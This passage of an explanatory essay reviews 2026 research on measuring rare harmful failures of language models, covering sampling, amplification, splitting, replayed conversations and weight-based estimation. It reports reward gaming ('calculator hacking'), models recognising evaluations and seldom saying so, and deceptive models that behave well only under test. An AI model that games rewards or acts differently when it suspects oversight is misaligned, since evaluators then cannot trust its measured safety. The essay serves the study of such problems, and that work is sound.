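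Angell and colleagues tested five open models, the smallest with about a billion parameters. They could estimate a rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. They checked the estimates against 10,000 direct samples per query, so the method is largely untested for rates much below one in 10,000.

Direct samples show that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely next token. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

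Importance sampling gives the right answer on average, but a limited sample includes only the kinds of harm that the unsafe version often produces. If the original model also fails in a way that the unsafe version rarely does, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the sample will show that a failure is missing.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) make failures more common by reversing a model's safety training. In their main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare two secret codes in a way that always takes the same time. The failure is an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand runs usually contain no failure, so the rule of three gives only an upper bound of 0.15% on the failure rate.

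The fine-tuning changed the log-probability of each possible next token. Reichherzer and colleagues subtract that change and keep going in the same direction, past the original model. When they went past the original by 4.5 times the change, 124 of 1,024 runs failed. They also use the token probabilities of those 124 failures to calculate how fast the failure rate is changing at that point, so one batch gives both the rate and the slope. They then extend the resulting line back to the fine-tuned model to estimate its failure rate.

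Of 41 estimates compared with direct counts, 37 were within a factor of three. The method estimated failure rates of about one in 100,000 from around 1,000 labelled runs, whereas direct counting can take hundreds of thousands. It requires access to both versions of the model and a failure that the fine-tuning has suppressed, so it doesn't apply to a pure imitator, which has had no safety training to reverse.

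In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapt a technique that physicists use to study rare changes in molecules. They start with a text, cut it at some point and let the model write a new ending. They then use a rule that favours unusual texts to decide whether to keep the new version. They repeat this many times, varying how strongly the rule favours unusual texts, then combine the samples and correct for the bias.

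They applied it to TinyStories-8M, a model with eight million parameters that writes children's stories, and estimated how often a story is very hard to read or has an unusually high or low probability. They chose a model this small so that they could also generate millions of stories directly. They expect that applying these techniques to commercial models will take major technical advances.

### Splitting a rare event into steps

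A one-in-a-billion event can be the last of nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened. An estimator can start with a few hundred random samples, keep the 10% closest to the event, make varied copies of them, and repeat until some samples reach the event. The product of the shares kept at each step estimates the event's probability.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates the probability of rare events using the internal activations of transformers with one to four layers. The rare event is an input that makes a chosen token the model's top choice, which happens with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. At these rates, importance sampling over inputs often finds no such input and returns an estimate of zero.

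Common scores for estimators can't handle a zero, so Parulekar and Liu devised one that stays finite and lets the user set how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Their own estimation method usually scored best when both errors counted about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates counted much more, as they should when the failure would be a catastrophe.

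In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply splitting to models that they can access only through prompts and answers. They use as few as 200 answers to estimate how often a model writes far too much or repeats itself. They tested ten open models for both faults, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for excessive length. A random process picks each prompt's tokens, so the prompts probably look little like what people type. Eshra and colleagues offer the results as a common standard for comparing models, not as rates to expect in deployment.

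Splitting requires a way to tell which samples are closer to the event. If the event is an answer reaching 10,000 tokens, a 5,000-token answer is halfway there. But a session in which an agent is about to delete a database may look like any other until the command appears.

### Replaying real conversations

The methods above depend on somebody choosing the queries. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take them from real use instead. They sample recent ChatGPT conversations at random, cut each one off after a user message, and let an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool. After the release, they repeat the measurement on real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was.

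The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5 after a release, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, it did no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

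The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

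They expected to notice a new kind of misaligned behaviour only if its rate was at least about 0.003%. By the rule of three, ruling out a behaviour that common takes 100,000 conversations in which it never appears. A harm at that rate would occur 30,000 times in the running example's billion episodes.

Each simulation also covers only one reply. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns of a chat, but that may not hold for a long agent session, where the danger may depend on what the agent did an hour earlier. Their main study excluded the coding product Codex and business customers' traffic.

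### Inputs that the tests leave out

If some kind of prompt makes up one in a million real episodes but never appears in the tests, no number of tests can show that the rate of harm is below one in a million. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they did no experiments where the distributions differ. Even small differences may matter, since Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

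Real traffic also changes while a model is in use. For many kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found more variation while a single model was in use than between that model and the next, though updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this variation. They suggest sampling the most recent conversations, which helps with gradual change but not with a new product or with attackers who adapt to the model's defences.

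Extrapolation also assumes that the tail doesn't suddenly change shape. Suppose one query in ten million contains a phrase that makes the model comply every time. A test of 900 queries has a 99.99% chance of missing it, in which case the ten highest scores would not reflect it. A check against 90,000 queries would also miss it 99% of the time, and the forecast would then appear to be confirmed. A billion queries would contain the phrase about 100 times.

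Reichherzer and colleagues found in their own measurements that the straight line on which their estimate depends bends once amplification makes the failure common enough, so they have to search for a point below the bend. They can check the other end of the line, where failures are rare, by brute force at a rate of one in 100,000, but nobody could do so at one in 100 billion.

### Does the model behave the same way in tests?

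A model may also act differently when it suspects a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports UK AI Security Institute results in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said so in only 2.3% of interactions.

A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave better as a result. But if a model avoided the harm whenever it recognised a test, and recognised 80% of them, only one test in five would provide any evidence, and the 300 deployments' worth of tests would become 1,500. Even that figure assumes that the tests it fails to recognise are as dangerous as real use. If it recognised every test, no amount of testing would help. Apollo Research (2026) also expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they have recognised a test.

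A faithful imitator could have the same fault without any plan to deceive, because people also behave better when they think somebody is watching. If the demonstrator would steal only when unobserved, the imitator would too.

Replaying real conversations reduces this problem. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as often in the replays as in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. The tests developers most need for catastrophic harms are harder to disguise, because few real conversations give a model a chance to take control of anything.

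### Estimating the risk without running the model

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, hopes to calculate the probability of catastrophe from a network's weights. The model isn't run, so it can't detect that it is being tested. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* presents this as a way to catch a deceptive model, which might behave well in every test but have internal structure that would cause catastrophe under some conditions.

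Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a second program, the catastrophe detector, reads the model's output and raises an alarm only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and the structure of the two programs shows that the conditions are independent, so the chance of an alarm is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, whereas observing an alarm would take around 10¹⁸. The estimate relies on independence, because a shared cause could make all three conditions hold together once in a million inputs.

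ARC's first method describes the likely inputs by a probability distribution and approximates how each layer of the network transforms it. The distribution after the last layer gives an estimate of the probability of an alarm. ARC considers this approach flawed because it doesn't keep track of how the network computed each value. Suppose one layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no answer from the input, and the next layer calculates the same answer again and compares the two. The answers always match, but a method that ignores the connection between them treats them as independent coin tosses and estimates that they match half the time.

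In early experiments on small transformers, methods of this kind beat plain sampling but not importance sampling. One of the researchers behind the agenda called this a negative but inconclusive result for it in a forum exchange, *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the project, describes how the team then moved to simpler networks.

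Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) report a clear success from that work in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, which studies basic networks whose weights are still random, as they are before training. Their algorithm tracks the averages of the activations, how pairs of activations vary together, and more complicated relationships among larger groups. They prove that for a fixed number of layers, it beats sampling once the layers are wide enough. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation.

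The advantage was greater for rare events. N samples give almost no information about probabilities far below 1/N. According to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithm used about as much computation as N samples and sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N with less than 30% error.

The algorithm relies on the weights being random, and it doesn't track the structure that training creates. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of very small trained networks for studying this problem. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough just to match sampling on one with 432 parameters, whereas Chinchilla has 70 billion.

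Success on large networks would still leave two problems. Somebody has to specify the distribution of inputs, and a deceptive model might cause harm only on an input that its developers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that someone might solve one day. The catastrophe detector also has to recognise the harm. ARC's default plan is to use a weaker, trusted model with more computing time as the detector, but a stronger model might take harmful actions that the weaker one can't identify.

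### The orders of magnitude out of reach

The table compares the lowest rates at which researchers have tested these methods with the rates that a 1% budget requires. The last two rows assume episodes of 1,000 tokens.

| | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful answers to one request, open models | 10⁻⁴ |
| Williams and colleagues | New misbehaviour per conversation, GPT-5 series | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
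| Jones and colleagues | The worst query in 90,000, Claude 3 and 3.5 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Specified failures, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | 10⁻⁵ |
| Parulekar and Liu | A single token, models with one to four layers | 10⁻⁹ |
| Required for the running example | Harm per episode | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Required for a year of Doubao's volume | Harm per episode | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

For models that people use, the best upper limit these studies put on the failure rate is six orders of magnitude above what the running example requires and nearly eleven above what Doubao requires. Judging a billion test episodes, far more than any of the studies did, would lower that limit to 3 × 10⁻⁹, which is still 300 times too high for the running example.

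Most of the figures in the upper rows are estimates, not guaranteed limits. But even if a developer could prove that a harm occurs in at most one episode in 100,000, a 1% budget would cover only 1,000 episodes, which is the number that just one of the million copies runs.
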